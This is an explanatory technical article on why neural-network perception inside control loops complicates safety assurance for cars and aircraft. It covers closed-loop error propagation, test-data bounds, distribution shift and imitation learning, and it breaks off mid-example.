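# Why learning components in the control loop complicate safety assurance for autonomous systems

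## What does it mean for a learned component to be in the control loop?

An autonomous system, such as a car that holds its lane or an aircraft that lands itself, measures its surroundings, computes what to do next and moves, many times a second, without a person giving each command. Many now contain a *learned component*, a part of the software, usually a neural network, whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it as rules. Engineers usually add one to interpret camera images, because it is very hard to write rules that find a runway in an array of pixels, while a network trained on labelled pictures of runways can find one most of the time.

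*Safety assurance* means showing that such a machine is safe enough for its intended use. Neural networks make this harder wherever they are used in it. In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the US National Academies assume that perception built with machine learning will never be perfect and that designers have to plan around its errors. A network in the control loop adds a further difficulty because its mistakes change its own future inputs. A network that steers a car, for example, helps determine where the camera points a second later, whereas a network that sorts photographs can get one wrong without affecting the next.

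### One car, one equation

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) studies a car that follows a curving highway lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. The *plant* is the physical thing being controlled, here the car with its mass, tyres and engine. Its *state*, written x, is the list of quantities that determine how it moves next: position, heading, speed, the angle between the car and the lane, and the sideways offset from the lane's centre.

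The car cannot directly measure most of these numbers. Its *sensor*, a camera, produces an image, from which a *state estimator* infers the useful quantities. In this car, the estimator relies on two neural networks: YOLO, which finds other vehicles, and LaneNet, which finds lane markings. The *controller* turns the estimates into throttle, brake and steering commands. The letter e, for environment, stands for light, fog and rain, which also affect the image but are not part of the car's state.

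Put together, the pieces give the equation of the closed loop:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(h(x(t), e)))

At time t the car is in state x(t) and the weather is e. The perception function h, which covers the camera and the networks, turns these into an estimate. The controller g turns the estimate into a command. The dynamics f take the current state and the command and produce the next state, x(t+1), which becomes the next input to h. Everything except h is standard control engineering. Miao and colleagues point out that established analysis would apply to the car if h were perfect or had reasonable error bounds, but YOLO and LaneNet have no such bounds.

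A lot of work on safe robot learning does not address this part of the problem. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff et al., 2021) reviews methods that learn the dynamics f or the controller g, and assumes throughout that the robot can measure its state directly, perhaps with some noise. This assumption is a sensible way to limit a review, but it leaves out h.

A toy version with a single number shows what the nesting does. Let d be the car's offset from the lane centre in metres, positive to the right, and suppose that at each step the controller removes half of the offset that the estimator outputs. With a perfect estimator, a car that starts 1 metre to the right moves to 0.5, then 0.25, and so on towards the centre. Now give the estimator a constant error, so that its output is always 0.4 metres too large. The update becomes

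d(t+1) = d(t) − 0.5 × (d(t) + 0.4) = 0.5 × d(t) − 0.2

and the car goes from 1 metre to 0.3, then −0.05, then −0.225, and settles at −0.4. There the estimator outputs exactly zero and the controller has nothing left to correct. The car drives on, 0.4 metres left of centre, and every picture the camera takes from then on comes from that position. Run the same estimator on recorded footage and it is wrong by the same 0.4 metres on every frame, but the footage rolls on regardless.

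### Stand-alone use and in-the-loop use

A learned component is *in the loop* if its output changes the inputs it receives later. Otherwise, this is *stand-alone use*. The same network with the same weights can be in either situation, depending on how it is used.

A landing aid for small aircraft makes a good test case. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, describe a system with one forward-looking camera. A neural network finds the runway in the image, and another extracts the runway's geometry from the cropped picture. Conventional software then converts the geometry into the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway and smooths the result over time. The system works in daylight and good visibility, from 2 nautical miles before the runway threshold down to 0.3. (The developer, a Swiss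 company called Daedalean, wrote the study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, and a notice in the document makes clear that it is not the agency's policy.)

When engineers run the estimator on recorded flights, its outputs cannot affect the aircraft's motion. The engineers need to show that, with each image judged on its own, the error exceeds a set limit on no more than a given fraction of similar images.

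Suppose instead that an autopilot takes the estimates as its control input. An error now moves the aircraft, so the next image shows the runway from the new position. A statement about single images is no longer enough to establish whether the aircraft reaches the runway. Slides titled *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis* illustrate the same distinction with an aircraft that has to avoid an intruder. An open-loop property concerns the network's output in one described situation, such as when the intruder is above and both aircraft are flying level. Closed-loop analysis tests high-level safety properties of the whole flight.

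A cockpit display falls between the recording and the autopilot. Balduzzi and colleagues carried out a hazard analysis for the display and, as an illustration outside the formal scope of their study, for the autopilot. They graded each failure by its worst plausible effect, as Minor, Major, Hazardous or Catastrophic.

| Failure | Shown to a pilot | Wired to an autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance wrong, system detects it | Minor | Minor |
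| Guidance lost, nobody alerted | Minor | Hazardous |
| Guidance wrong, nobody alerted | Major | Catastrophic |
| Internal monitoring lost | Major | Catastrophic |

The camera and the networks are the same in both columns, but the guidance function moves from development assurance level C to level A, the most demanding in aviation, because undetected wrong guidance can now fly a working aircraft into the ground. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes an approach that fits this pattern. Regulators would approve a system for particular pairs of use and context, and revise the list of pairs as they learn.

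The display is a borderline case. A pilot who sees the needle drift left and turns left in response moves the aircraft, which changes the next image. By the test above, the loop is closed, with a human inside it. The ratings in the middle column are mild because the pilot can also see through the windscreen. The analysis describes the undetected error as guidance that looks correct to the crew, yet assumes that the crew will notice it by visual confirmation and correct the approach. That assumption about people may well hold in daylight with the runway in plain view. But if pilots come to follow the needle without looking up, they serve only as actuators, and the advisory system is an in-the-loop system.

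The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same distinction to grade applications in its machine learning guidance: Level 1 applications assist a human, Level 2 applications team with a human, and Level 3 applications provide advanced automation. Balduzzi and colleagues place the cockpit display at Level 1 and the autopilot at Levels 2 to 3.

### What test data can settle

When a learned component is used on its own, testers can gather evidence about it in a well-understood way. They collect test samples independently of one another from the conditions in which people will use the component, keep the samples away from the developers, and count the failures.

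Developers usually train on one data set and compare candidate models on another, the validation set. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that after enough rounds of comparison, developers have in effect trained on the validation set too, so a good score on it means less than it appears to. The development process in their paper therefore keeps a third set secret from the developers for the final measurement. Ideally, a different team builds that set from the written requirements, which also checks whether the requirements describe the conditions of use clearly enough for outsiders to collect data from them. The developers must also define failure beforehand, for example as an error in the estimated position above a stated limit.

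Now the arithmetic. Let p be the unknown probability that the component fails on a sample drawn from the conditions of use. If the samples are independent, the chance of seeing no failure at all in n of them is (1 − p)^n. Ask how large p could be before a clean result becomes a fluke, meaning something that would happen less than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the upper bound on p at 95% confidence is about 3/n. With 3,000 samples and no failures, the bound is about 0.1%. If the true failure rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 samples would be less than 5%.

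This result doesn't depend on how the component works, so it holds for a neural network with millions of weights as well as for a thermometer. But low bounds require many samples. A bound of one in a million takes three million samples without a failure, and a single failure would raise the bound.

Independent samples are also hard to get. At 30 frames a second, 3,000 consecutive video frames cover 100 seconds of a single approach to one runway in the same sunlight. If the network misreads that runway, it will probably misread it for most of the 100 seconds, so counting the frames as 3,000 independent samples would greatly overstate the evidence that the system is reliable. Balduzzi and colleagues measure how long their network's errors stay correlated in time.

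Careful collection can deal with all of that. But a component in the control loop helps to create the conditions in which it is used, and this breaks a different assumption, that the samples come from those conditions. In the landing data, for example, most of the recorded approaches lie close to the runway's centreline and at the common descent angles of 3.5 to 4.5 degrees. The engineers count this as a strength, since the data should resemble what the system will encounter in operation. There are few samples from approaches that are both steep and far off to the side, because such approaches are potentially dangerous to fly. When the engineers divided the range of aircraft positions into 1,000 cells, about 700 contained data, and the empty ones corresponded to dangerous flight situations.

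Those empty cells hardly matter in a study of recorded flights. But an autopilot that acts on a bad estimate may steer the aircraft into one of them, where the 0.1% bound doesn't apply because it describes only the approaches in the test set. This change in what the system encounters, caused by its own actions, is called *closed-loop distribution shift*.

### Safety as a property of the whole loop

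If a failure rate per image is the wrong quantity, safety has to be defined in terms of the plant. The definition usually starts with an *unsafe set*, the states that the system must never enter. For the highway car, Miao and colleagues define it as all states where the offset from the lane centre is at least half the lane's width. For obstacle avoidance, it would be the states where the vehicle touches an obstacle. For each starting state and environment under consideration, the loop equation generates a sequence of states. The system is safe if none of these sequences enters the unsafe set.

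The *reachable set* contains every state the closed loop can reach from the given starting states. Safety means that the reachable set contains no unsafe states. Computing the reachable set can be very hard, so an alternative is to find an *invariant set*, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. If an invariant set contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, the system is safe for as long as it runs.

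Engineers like this method because a short calculation about one step can cover a drive of any length, as the toy car shows. Suppose the lane is 3.6 metres wide, so that the unsafe set begins at an offset of 1.8 metres, and the estimator's error never exceeds 1 metre in either direction. If the car's offset is at most 1 metre, then after one step the car keeps half of that offset and picks up at most half of the error, so the new offset is at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 metre. The interval from −1 to 1 is therefore invariant, and a car that starts inside it never reaches the unsafe set.

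The word "never" carries the whole argument. It refers to every state in the interval and every kind of weather, and a test score does not supply it. Suppose the estimator stays within 1 metre on 99.9% of frames and is off by 3 metres on the rest. One such frame can throw the toy car from an offset of 1 metre to an offset of 2, out of its lane. (A real car does not jump sideways in one frame, which gives it some protection against isolated errors and none against persistent ones.)

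The *control-invariant set* is a related notion with a confusingly similar name. For every state in such a set, some command keeps the plant inside it. The actual controller may not pick that command, because it acts on an estimate of the state. Miao and colleagues assume a controller that would keep the car inside a safe set if perception were perfect, then observe that this guarantee no longer holds with the real perception networks, for example in fog.

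Not every application can require that safety constraints are never violated. Brunke and colleagues distinguish three strengths of safety requirement. A hard constraint holds at all times, a probabilistic constraint holds with at least a stated probability, and a soft constraint only penalises violations. Most claims about learned perception that rest on testing can at best be probabilistic, and they are claims about safety only if the probability refers to the behaviour of the control loop.

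Safety in control engineering has historically meant invariance of safe sets, according to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation. The report describes learned vision and neural-network policies as a challenge to this kind of safety because both are difficult to verify formally. It calls for new forms of certification where perception and control are deeply intertwined, as when visual input guides an aircraft's autopilot.

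### The terms of assurance, and what "learned" leaves open

*Verification* means checking whether a system meets its specification, and *validation* means checking whether it serves its safety purpose in the real world. If the specification allows the lane estimator an error of 0.2 metres, engineers verify the estimator by checking that its error stays within that limit, and validate it by checking whether a car that uses it stays in its lane.

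Learned perception makes verification in particular difficult, because there is little to verify against. There is no accepted way to write down what it means for an image to contain a car. The National Academies describe the data as the real specification of a learned component, but an incomplete one, since nobody can collect an example of every possible input.

*Certification* is the formal process by which an authority accepts that a system meets the applicable requirements. An *assurance case*, or safety case when the subject is safety, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, calls for such arguments from developers. An assurance case for the landing system's display could rely heavily on test samples and on what the pilot can see. A case for the autopilot would need to explain how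 errors in the image affect the aircraft's path.

All of this applies even to a network that has stopped learning, because the feedback in the loop equation runs through the plant and doesn't depend on the network's weights changing. Balduzzi and colleagues treat learning as finished before take-off. They train a model on one set of computers, convert it for the aircraft's hardware and then test it again, since the conversion may have altered it. After that, h is a fixed function. Its inputs in flight may be unexpected, but the evidence gathered on the ground is still about the same h that is flying.

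Retraining between releases replaces h with a new function. The National Academies consider such updates unavoidable for systems that encounter novel objects, such as a type of vehicle that did not exist when the first data were collected. If a component continues to learn in operation, h also changes during the drive or flight. Control engineers faced a similar choice before neural networks. Brunke and colleagues explain that robust control uses one fixed controller for all disturbances within a stated bound, while adaptive control adjusts the controller's parameters online. A robot that learns during operation needs a guarantee for its final policy and for every policy it tries while learning.

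## Why can a more accurate estimator make the loop less safe?

In a control loop, the state estimator with the smaller average error on shared test data can be the less safe choice, even when the test data match the conditions of use. Average error is the usual basis for choosing between estimators.

### Two estimators

Take a plant with a single state x, which the controller should hold at zero:

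x(t+1) = 1.1 × x(t) + u(t)

With no command (u = 0), the state x grows by 10% at each step. The controller sets u to −0.6 times the estimate of x. If the estimate is exact, the next state is 1.1x − 0.6x = 0.5x, so the state halves at each step.

Estimator A's error can be anything between −0.1 and 0.1, whatever the state. Each step halves the state and adds at most 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the state settles within 0.06/0.5 = 0.12 of zero.

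Estimator B is exact when x is between −1 and 1 and returns a tenth of the true value otherwise. Suppose that 0.1% of the test states lie just outside that range. B is wrong by about 0.9 on those states and exact on the rest, so its mean error is about 0.0009. If A's errors are spread evenly over their range, A's mean error is 0.05, more than fifty times as large. B also has the lower root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, at about 0.03 compared with 0.06 for A.

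Now a gust of wind pushes the state to 1.1. With A in the loop, the next state is 0.55, give or take 0.06, and the plant is soon back near zero. With B in the loop, the controller receives an estimate of 0.11 and commands −0.066, so the state grows by 4% to 1.144. B's estimate is still wrong there, so the state grows by another 4% at the next step. It doubles in about 18 steps and does not return to near zero.

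B's loop works better than A's if nothing pushes the state past 1. But an average weights each error by how often it appears in the test data, and doesn't reflect where the plant goes afterwards.

### Errors that act like a change of controller

Beyond 1, B's error has the same effect as using an exact estimator with a controller ten times weaker, because the command is −0.6 times a tenth of x, or −0.06x. The number that multiplies the state, here 0.6 or 0.06, is the controller's *gain*. This plant is stable only if 1.1 minus the gain lies between −1 and 1, so the gain has to be between 0.1 and 2.1. An estimator that returned a fifth of the true value, an error of 80%, would give a gain of 0.12, and the state would still shrink slowly to zero. B's error of 90% is too large because it gives a gain of 0.06, which is below the 0.1 minimum.

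In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues make the same substitution for plants with many state variables. An estimate that is off by some factor multiplies the corresponding gains by that factor.

B is therefore dangerous only in combination with this controller. If the gain is raised to 1.5, the state is multiplied by −0.4 at each step inside the accurate region and by 0.95 outside it, so it returns to zero from anywhere. But the higher gain also amplifies ordinary errors, so with A the state settles within 0.25 of zero instead of 0.12.

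Delay can do similar damage even without estimation error. If the original controller receives perfect estimates that are two steps old, the state swings from side to side, a little further each time. With estimates one step old, it still settles. This matters for learned components because larger networks tend to be both more accurate and slower. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues simulated a small racing car braking to a stop with state estimates from a network on a remote server. When they raised the network's delay from 0.02 to 0.04 seconds without changing its accuracy, the car's deviation from the ideal trajectory doubled, from 21.36 to 42.66 on their error measure. A slower network can still perform better if it is accurate enough. In another of their comparisons, the deviation was 113.57 with an onboard network and 41.04 with a remote one that had half the error but took about ten times as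 long to deliver its estimates.

The calculation for A, like the earlier one for the toy car, needs an error limit that holds at every state the loop can reach, not just on average. To extend it to larger systems, engineers take the set of states the plant might be in, move that set forward as if the estimates were perfect, widen it by the largest push an estimation error can cause, and repeat. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues compute reachable sets this way.

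The limit need not be the same everywhere. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) lets the perception error grow as the plant moves away from the states in the training data. This error pushes the plant further out, which allows a larger error, so the method requires the effect to shrink with each repetition. In the example, if the error is at most s times the size of the state, the next state is at most (0.5 + 0.6s) times the present one, and it shrinks as long as s is below 0.83. B's error beyond 1 has s = 0.9, so this bound does not guarantee that the state shrinks.

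How much error a loop tolerates also depends on the plant. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, simulated a cart balancing a one-metre pole. A network located a single point on the pole in camera images, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) moved the cart. The researchers hid the top of the pole so that the network had to locate a lower point. Control theory predicts that this makes the task harder, because any controller must then amplify sensor noise more. Putting the experiment's numbers into their formula gives a worst-case amplification of at least 2.1 when the point is at 0.9 metres and at least 2.9 when it is at 0.8.

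The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the pole stayed up for ten seconds. The percentages are the network's error relative to the range of positions, and they hardly changed with the height of the point.

| Height of visible point | Exact position | Depth camera (0.03% error) | Colour camera (0.25% error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 m | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
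| 0.8 m | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 m | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

More accurate sensing never performed worse here. But with an error of 0.25%, more than half of the trials succeeded at one height, while failure was almost certain ten centimetres lower.

### When can engineers design the estimator and the controller apart?

Control engineers encountered this problem decades before anyone used neural networks in cars. Their best-known reason for treating the estimator and controller separately is the *separation principle*, which applies to linear plants, where doubling both the state and the command doubles the effect.

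The standard estimator for such a plant runs a simulation of it, feeds both the same commands, and uses each new measurement to correct the simulation. The estimation error is the difference between the plant and the simulation. The commands cancel out of this difference, so the controller cannot make the error larger. If the error dies away on its own, and the controller would stabilise the plant given the true state, then the estimator and controller are stable together, and separate teams can build them. This result does not apply to B, because its error depends on where the plant is and therefore on the commands.

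The principle also assumes that the simulation matches the plant exactly. In the 1960s engineers developed a design that is optimal under this assumption. It combines a *Kalman filter*, the linear estimator with the smallest mean squared error, with a *linear-quadratic regulator*, the controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared state deviations and squared commands. The regulator on its own, with access to the true state, has wide guaranteed stability margins. According to Bernhardsson and Åström's *Control System Design*, the loop stays stable if the commands act on the plant at half their intended strength or at any greater strength.

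Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked what guarantee survives once the Kalman filter supplies the state. The whole abstract reads "There are none." His proof is a counterexample with two state variables. Let m be the actual strength of the commands relative to the strength that the filter assumes, so that m should be 1. The loop can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(d × f), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

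Here q is the weight the designer puts on state deviations, and σ is the intensity of the random disturbances. With q = σ = 1, commands that act 6% too strongly make the loop unstable. With both at 10,000, an excess of 0.01% is enough. This is consistent with the separation principle, which guarantees stability only when m is exactly 1. Many optimal designs have decent margins, but designers have to check each one.

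Doyle suggested deliberately making the filter less than optimal by designing it for noise that isn't there. *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) later proved a related trade-off for linear estimators. The paper assumes that engineers learn the camera's noise level from training data, and analyzes how much the estimation error rises when the real noise differs. Within the range studied, the Kalman filter is the most accurate estimator and also the most sensitive to such a change, and making an estimator less sensitive makes it less accurate. In a simulated path-following task, the vehicle with the Kalman filter tracked the path better under the expected noise, but the vehicle with a deliberately less accurate filter tracked it better when the noise variance was 25 times as large.

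The paper's title claims more than the theorem supports. Sensitivity here means only how much performance changes, so an estimator that ignores the camera is the least sensitive of all. The Kalman filter also still performed best in the simulations while the noise stayed close to the expected level. The narrower practical lesson is that tuning an estimator for the best score under one set of conditions can make it less tolerant of others.

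For nonlinear plants, such as most vehicles during hard manoeuvres, the separation between estimator and controller generally fails. Engelsman and Klein (2026) explain in *Revisiting Certainty Equivalence* that the usual estimators correct themselves with a linear approximation of the plant around the current estimate. A wrong estimate therefore produces a wrong correction, and the effect grows during aggressive motion. Engineers often design the two parts separately anyway and rely on the errors staying small. In simulated quadrotor flights at up to 57.6 km/h, a controller that accounted for the estimator's corrections had stability margins up to 55% better than the classical design.

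### What does learning add?

All of the results above start from some description of the estimator's error, such as a limit or a noise level. Learned components usually have no such description, as with the lane and vehicle detectors of Miao and colleagues. Perception contracts are attempts to supply one after the fact.

The errors are also less regular than textbook noise, which varies independently from one reading to the next. Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, warn that perception modules can have heavily biased errors that depend on the state. The modules may also return the same output for very different states. Estimator B returns 0.5 both when the state is 0.5 and when it is 5. A strong enough controller can tolerate this because both states need a push in the same direction. But if a network gives the same output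 for a car at the left edge of the lane and a car at the right edge, no controller that relies on that output alone can steer both back.

Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, measured how irregular position errors affect the safety of a simulated robot arm. A safety filter simulated the arm's next planned movements and, if it predicted a violation such as knocking over an object, looked for a safer alternative. With exact object positions, the filter raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 percentage points on one set of tasks. Bolla then gave it positions that a network estimated from camera images, with a median error of 0.56 mm for the objects that the arm should leave alone. The safety gain was 6.5 points smaller than with artificial bell-curve noise that had almost the same median error, 0.53 mm. One in ten of the network's readings was off by at least 3.4 mm. The network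 was less accurate for the objects the arm was handling, and at a quarter of decisions its errors made the filter register a violation as having already happened, which stopped the filter from intervening. The study covers one kind of filter in simulation, but comparing these two sources by median error would not have revealed the difference in safety.

Finally, faults are harder to find when the input is an image. Testing values of x from −10 to 10 is enough to find B's fault. But even the small images in the pole-balancing experiment have 12,000 pixels, and a change in lighting alters them when the plant's state stays the same. No one can test every possible image to find where a network starts to return a tenth of the true value.

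### Feedback also corrects errors

The loop can also make errors matter less than a component test would suggest. Suppose estimator C returns zero on three frames out of four, whatever the state, and the exact value on the fourth. Over four steps the state is multiplied by 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.67, so it shrinks by about a third every four steps. One exact estimate in four is enough because the controller needs only the plant's current state, not its history.

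Random errors also partly cancel. If the estimator's errors are independent from step to step with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the state in the original loop settles at about 0.07.

*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) turns this kind of reasoning into a sufficient condition for stability and tests it on a simulated adaptive cruise control with corrupted and misleading perception. The condition is for stability "in the mean square sense", which concerns the average of the squared state over many runs. If the example plant's estimator goes blank at random with probability p and is otherwise exact, the average squared state is multiplied at each step by 0.25 × (1 − p) + 1.21 × p, which is below 1 when p is less than 0.78.

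The loop can therefore remain stable with an estimator that fails on 78% of frames, yet lose control of the plant with B, which fails on 0.1% of test states. The blank frames come at random, so good frames keep arriving wherever the plant is. B's failures all sit in one region, and they keep the plant there. Feedback can compensate for failures that are brief and unrelated to the state if the controller has enough reserve strength to correct the resulting drift. It fails when an error grows with the state faster than the controller can tolerate, or persists for many frames in a row.

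The more accurate estimator also does worse when there is little margin between the state and the unsafe set. Three blank frames let a state of 1 grow to 1.33 before the next correction, so if the unsafe set begins at 1.2, the correction comes too late. A stability result does not rule this out, since it allows large excursions as long as they die away.

The balance can therefore change during a single journey. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models equally likely perception failures in different driving situations. In its model, failures at high speed do more harm on the open road than at an intersection, but failures at low speed do more harm at an intersection. For learned policies, *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) proposes testing a particular state directly by adding a disturbance the size of the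 policy's typical error, letting the policy choose a new action at every step, and measuring whether the disturbance grows or decays.

### Ranking errors by their effect on the trajectory

If some errors matter far more than others, developers should know which ones before they work on reducing them. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) grades object detectors' errors on recorded driving data by how hard the car would have to brake or steer as a result. By its braking measure, 70% to 84% of missed objects were graded as safe. Several hundred per detector were graded as imminent dangers, but that is an upper limit because the method ignores lanes and so counts some oncoming cars that would have passed safely.

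Zhu, Li and colleagues apply the idea to a limited computing budget in *Safety-Driven DNN Sizing for Vehicular CPS*. Their simulated racing car uses three networks, which estimate the width of the track, the car's sideways position and its orientation. To decide which estimate should get the largest network, they disturb each one in a linear approximation of the closed loop and calculate how much more the loop can stretch the state. The loop was slightly more sensitive to disturbances in width and sideways position (5.62) than in orientation (5.28).

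They then drove the car from 21 starting positions with different combinations of small, medium and large networks, and measured its average distance from the trajectory that perfect estimates would have produced. With the total size fixed at 408 kB, the average distance was 0.0518 when the small network estimated orientation and 0.0736 when it estimated sideways position. A well-chosen set of networks totalling only 114 kB averaged 0.0531, which was also better than the worse 408 kB set.

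The results published by Zhu and colleagues include an even more direct example, which they do not discuss. One configuration uses a large network to estimate width and small networks to estimate orientation and sideways position. When a large network replaces the small orientation network and the other two stay the same, the mean squared error of the orientation estimate falls from 0.0930 to 0.0205, but the car's average deviation rises from 0.0625 to 0.0736. Perhaps the old orientation errors had partly cancelled the errors in sideways position. The increase could also be chance, because the results have no error bars, and replacing a medium orientation network with the large one halves the deviation when the other two networks are small.

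## Why do data gathered before deployment stop being representative?

Estimator B is exact where its test data are plentiful and badly wrong just outside that region. Learned components often behave like this, because training reduces their errors only on the kinds of states in the data. Those states are usually ones that a skilled human or an earlier version of the software reached. A new component drives a little differently, so it reaches different states.

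### How a small error leads to unfamiliar states

The effect is easiest to see in *imitation learning*, which trains a policy (the rule that maps observations to actions) on recordings of an expert. In its simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, each recorded moment is a separate training example. The network learns to predict the expert's steering command from a camera image.

Suppose the expert never strays more than 0.3 metres from the centre of the lane. The recordings then contain many thousands of images from near the centre and none from a metre to the right. A network trained on them makes a small steering error that leaves the car 0.35 metres from the centre. The training data contain few images like the next one, so the network's next command is worse and the car drifts to 0.5 metres, where the images differ even more from the training data. The expert would have steered back at once,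 but the recordings contain no examples of that correction because the expert never drifted that far.

Closed-loop distribution shift can occur even when the road, the weather and the traffic stay the same, unlike the shift caused by snow, a new city or an unfamiliar type of vehicle, which also affects stand-alone components. A photo sorter trained in summer may do badly on winter pictures, but its developers can collect winter test pictures before they even build the sorter. Closed-loop shift depends on the component's own mistakes, so its developers can't collect the right data without running the component or imitating its mistakes. Each new version can cause problems in different states, since even recalibrating a detector changes the states a car visits. The two kinds of shift can also combine, as when fog causes a bad estimate that leaves the car in an unusual position in fog.

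More recordings from the same expert may not help. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a simple controller trained to steer a kart from images in a racing game where the kart can fall off the track. With behaviour cloning, extra laps of human driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all much alike and taught the controller little about recovering. The same problem appeared in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned controller often ended up right against an obstacle and got stuck, because it had no example of how to get away.

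### Why the cost can grow with the square of the time

In 2010 Ross and Bagnell proved a limit on the penalty these *compounding errors* can cause. Suppose a policy runs for T steps, where T is called the *horizon*. On the states the expert visits, the policy chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε at each step. Each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the car is outside its lane and 0 otherwise. For simplicity, we assume the expert's own penalty is zero.

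Until its first mistake, the policy passes through the same states as the expert would, so the error rate ε applies. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε. After that, the policy may be in states that the expert never visited, and ε gives no information about what it does there. In the worst case, every remaining step costs 1, counting step t itself, which makes T − t + 1 in total. Adding up over all the steps at which the first mistake could come gives

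ε × (T + (T − 1) + ... + 1) = ε × T × (T + 1) / 2

This is never more than ε × T², the form in which Ross and colleagues restate the bound.

With ε = 0.0001 and T = 100, a test on the expert's recordings would find 0.01 mistakes per drive on average. The worst case is 0.0001 × 5,050, or about 0.5 bad steps per drive, fifty times as many. Doubling the drive's length doubles the expected number of mistakes on the recordings to 0.02, but roughly quadruples the worst-case number of bad steps to 2.

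The average of 0.5 comes from an uneven distribution. About 99 drives in 100 contain no mistakes, and the remaining one goes wrong for half its length on average.

The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, because some problems behave this way. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example whose formula gives 0.50 mistakes for the same numbers. The formula fits a predictor that, after one mistake, gets every later output wrong until a second mistake cancels the first. A lane-keeping car usually does better, because feedback also corrects errors. If each mistake led to five bad steps before the car returned to situations like those in its training data, the total would be about 0.0001 × 100 × 5 = 0.05, and it would grow in proportion to T.

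### Collecting data on the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, that gives the policy examples of recovery:

1. The expert drives, and a first policy learns from the recordings.
2. That policy drives. For each state it reaches, the expert supplies the action that the expert would have taken there.
3. The new examples join the old ones, and the next policy learns from all of them.
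4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and at the end the developers keep the policy that performs best in validation.

DAgger can restore linear growth because it reduces the error rate on the states that the policy itself reaches. Let c be the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the expert chooses every action in a drive, and we then hand the steps over to the policy one at a time, beginning with the first. Each handover adds at most c times the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert at that step. If this probability averages ε on the policy's own states, T handovers add at most c × T × ε.

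With c = 5 and the earlier numbers, that is 0.05 again. But if recovery from a mistake is impossible, for example because the kart has left the track and nobody puts it back, c can be as large as T and the growth is quadratic again.

The algorithm also may not reach an error rate as low as 0.0001. It guarantees that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to c × T, at least one of the policies has an error rate on its own states close to the best that any single policy could achieve on all the states visited so far. Those states include many unusual ones, which a small network may handle less well than it handled the expert's tidy laps.

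In the kart game, with one lap of about 1,000 images per round, DAgger's policy almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never did after 15. In Super Mario Bros., it covered an average distance of about 3,000 on stages about 4,250 long.

DAgger requires an unfinished policy to run. In the game, the software puts a fallen kart back on the track. In a real car, the early policies would have to drive to produce the data, and they would make the most mistakes. For the landing system of Balduzzi and colleagues, filling the empty cells in the data this way would mean letting a bad autopilot fly dangerous approaches. DAgger allows the expert to take control for a random share of the steps in early rounds, which reduces the risk but also yields less data about the policy's own behaviour. Developers can run the early rounds in a simulator instead, if its images and physics are close enough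 to the real ones.

Labelling can also be difficult, because a human expert has to give the right steering command for a situation the policy steered into, without feeling how the car responds. Labelling is easier for a state estimator, because its label is the true state, which a precise positioning system can often measure. But the plant still has to reach that state before it can be measured.

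### Exponential growth with continuous actions

The Ross and Bagnell argument treats each action as either right or wrong, which suits a game controller with buttons. But a steering angle is continuous, and a network's output will nearly always differ slightly from the expert's, so what matters is whether these small differences stay small.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that they may not, even under conditions that look favourable. In their problems, the expert is deterministic and smooth, meaning that its response changes gradually with the state. The plant is *stable*, in the strong sense that if two copies of it receive slightly different commands for a while, the difference between them later dies away exponentially. This holds both without a controller and with the expert in control. Yet there are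 families of such problems in which any smooth, deterministic imitator that learns only from the expert's recordings can end up with an error that grows at least as fast as 1.05^T, relative to the best achievable error on the expert's states. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. (The growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the imitator is.)

The proof relies on two plants that look identical in the recordings. Each has a state made up of two numbers, y and z, and receives two commands, u and v. With the values from the proof, they are:

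Plant 1: y(t+1) = 1.25y + 0.375z + u, and z(t+1) = −0.375y + 0.5z + v

Plant 2: y(t+1) = −0.9375y + 0.375z + u, and z(t+1) = 0.5z + v

With no commands, both plants settle to zero. In plant 1, y would grow by 25% per step on its own, but its link with z prevents this growth.

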